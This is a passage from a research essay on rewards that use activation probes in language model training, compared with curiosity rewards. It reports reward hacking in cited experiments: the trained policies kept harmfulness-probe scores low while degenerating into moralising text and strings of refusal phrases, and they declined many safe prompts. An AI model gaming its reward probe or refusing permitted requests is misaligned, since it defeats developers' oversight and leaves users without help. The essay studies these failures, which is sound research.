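A concept can still be read along its old direction after training rotates it. If the average activations for harmful and harmless text are 2 units apart and the direction between them rotates by 60 degrees, they are still 1 unit apart along the old direction. That is enough to separate the two kinds of text easily if other variation along that direction is small, but a cutoff chosen before training may now be wrong.

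*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how a cutoff can fail. A probe fitted to the original model gave positive scores to problems whose answers could be derived. In ten later versions of the model, problems whose answers could not be derived also got positive average scores, between 2 and 13, compared with 22 to 27 for derivable ones. A reward based on the original cutoff would often have been wrong, while one that only compared scores would have been wrong much less often.

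### How far the comparison with curiosity holds

The closest parallel to curiosity rewards is that the features can change during training. When a reader uses the current policy's activations, the same text's score can drift, as ICM's reward for pushing the crate did. These features lack the stability that Burda and colleagues wanted for curiosity. Drift is also harder to avoid in a language model. ICM's encoder and policy have separate weights, but a language model's policy produces the features itself, so every policy update can change the reward.

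The parallel with ICM is weaker because its forward model keeps learning from the agent's latest experience, whereas a concept reader usually stays fixed. The researchers who updated their probes refitted them to the same labelled answers each time, so that the scores would still mean the same thing after the activations changed.

A language model also has less influence over the data behind its reward. The policy being trained writes the texts that a reader scores, but in these experiments it didn't choose the examples the readers learned from. It therefore couldn't gain by supplying misleading examples, although refitting a reader on its own answers could bring back the hidden incentive to do so.

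Stopping gradients protects a language model's features less than it protects the world model in Keller and colleagues' Dreamer agents. In those agents, the reward can affect the world model only through the data. In a language model, the policy and the features share weights, so the first term of the gradient can still change the features as a side effect.

A frozen copy works somewhat like the fixed random target in RND. But RND's predictor keeps learning, whereas a fixed reader on a frozen copy always gives the same text the same score. The copy also needs useful features from the start, and in that respect it is more like the pretrained encoder that Burda and colleagues considered for curiosity.

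A curiosity reward is supposed to fade as the agent learns, whereas a concept reward has to keep measuring the same thing for as long as the developer uses it. If the penalty for the same harmful answer fell from 1 to 0.1, training would barely discourage that answer, even though it was just as harmful as before.

A reward that fades can also correct mistakes that a permanent score would preserve. A curious agent that wastes time on an unfamiliar but useless object usually stops earning reward for it. But if a frozen reader scores worthless text highly, the score stays high no matter how often the policy writes that text.

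### What a frozen copy may misjudge

The frozen copy and its reader learned from text that existed before the policy's training, so they may not fit what the policy later writes. Fel and colleagues saw this problem when they extended their harmfulness experiment to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. The harmfulness scores stayed at 0.01, but answers to harmful prompts grew into long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases. The Mistral policy also answered only 40% of safe prompts, and the Llama policy only 58%. Freezing the copy kept its representation stable, but the policies could still exploit the reader by changing their text.

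Prasad and colleagues found no comparable decline in 360 steps of training. Their model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Their reward also included ratings of whether each correction was legible and relevant, which lowered the reward for meaningless text. The reward probes selected successful corrections about as often when run on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's, though this test used a single training run. They warn that further training might still teach a model to exploit the probes.

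A developer could occasionally replace the frozen copy with a newer version of the policy, much as BYOL-Explore slowly updates its target encoder. The newer copy might represent the policy's current text better, but its activations on older text would also differ from the previous copy's, so the developer would have to check or refit the reader after each replacement.
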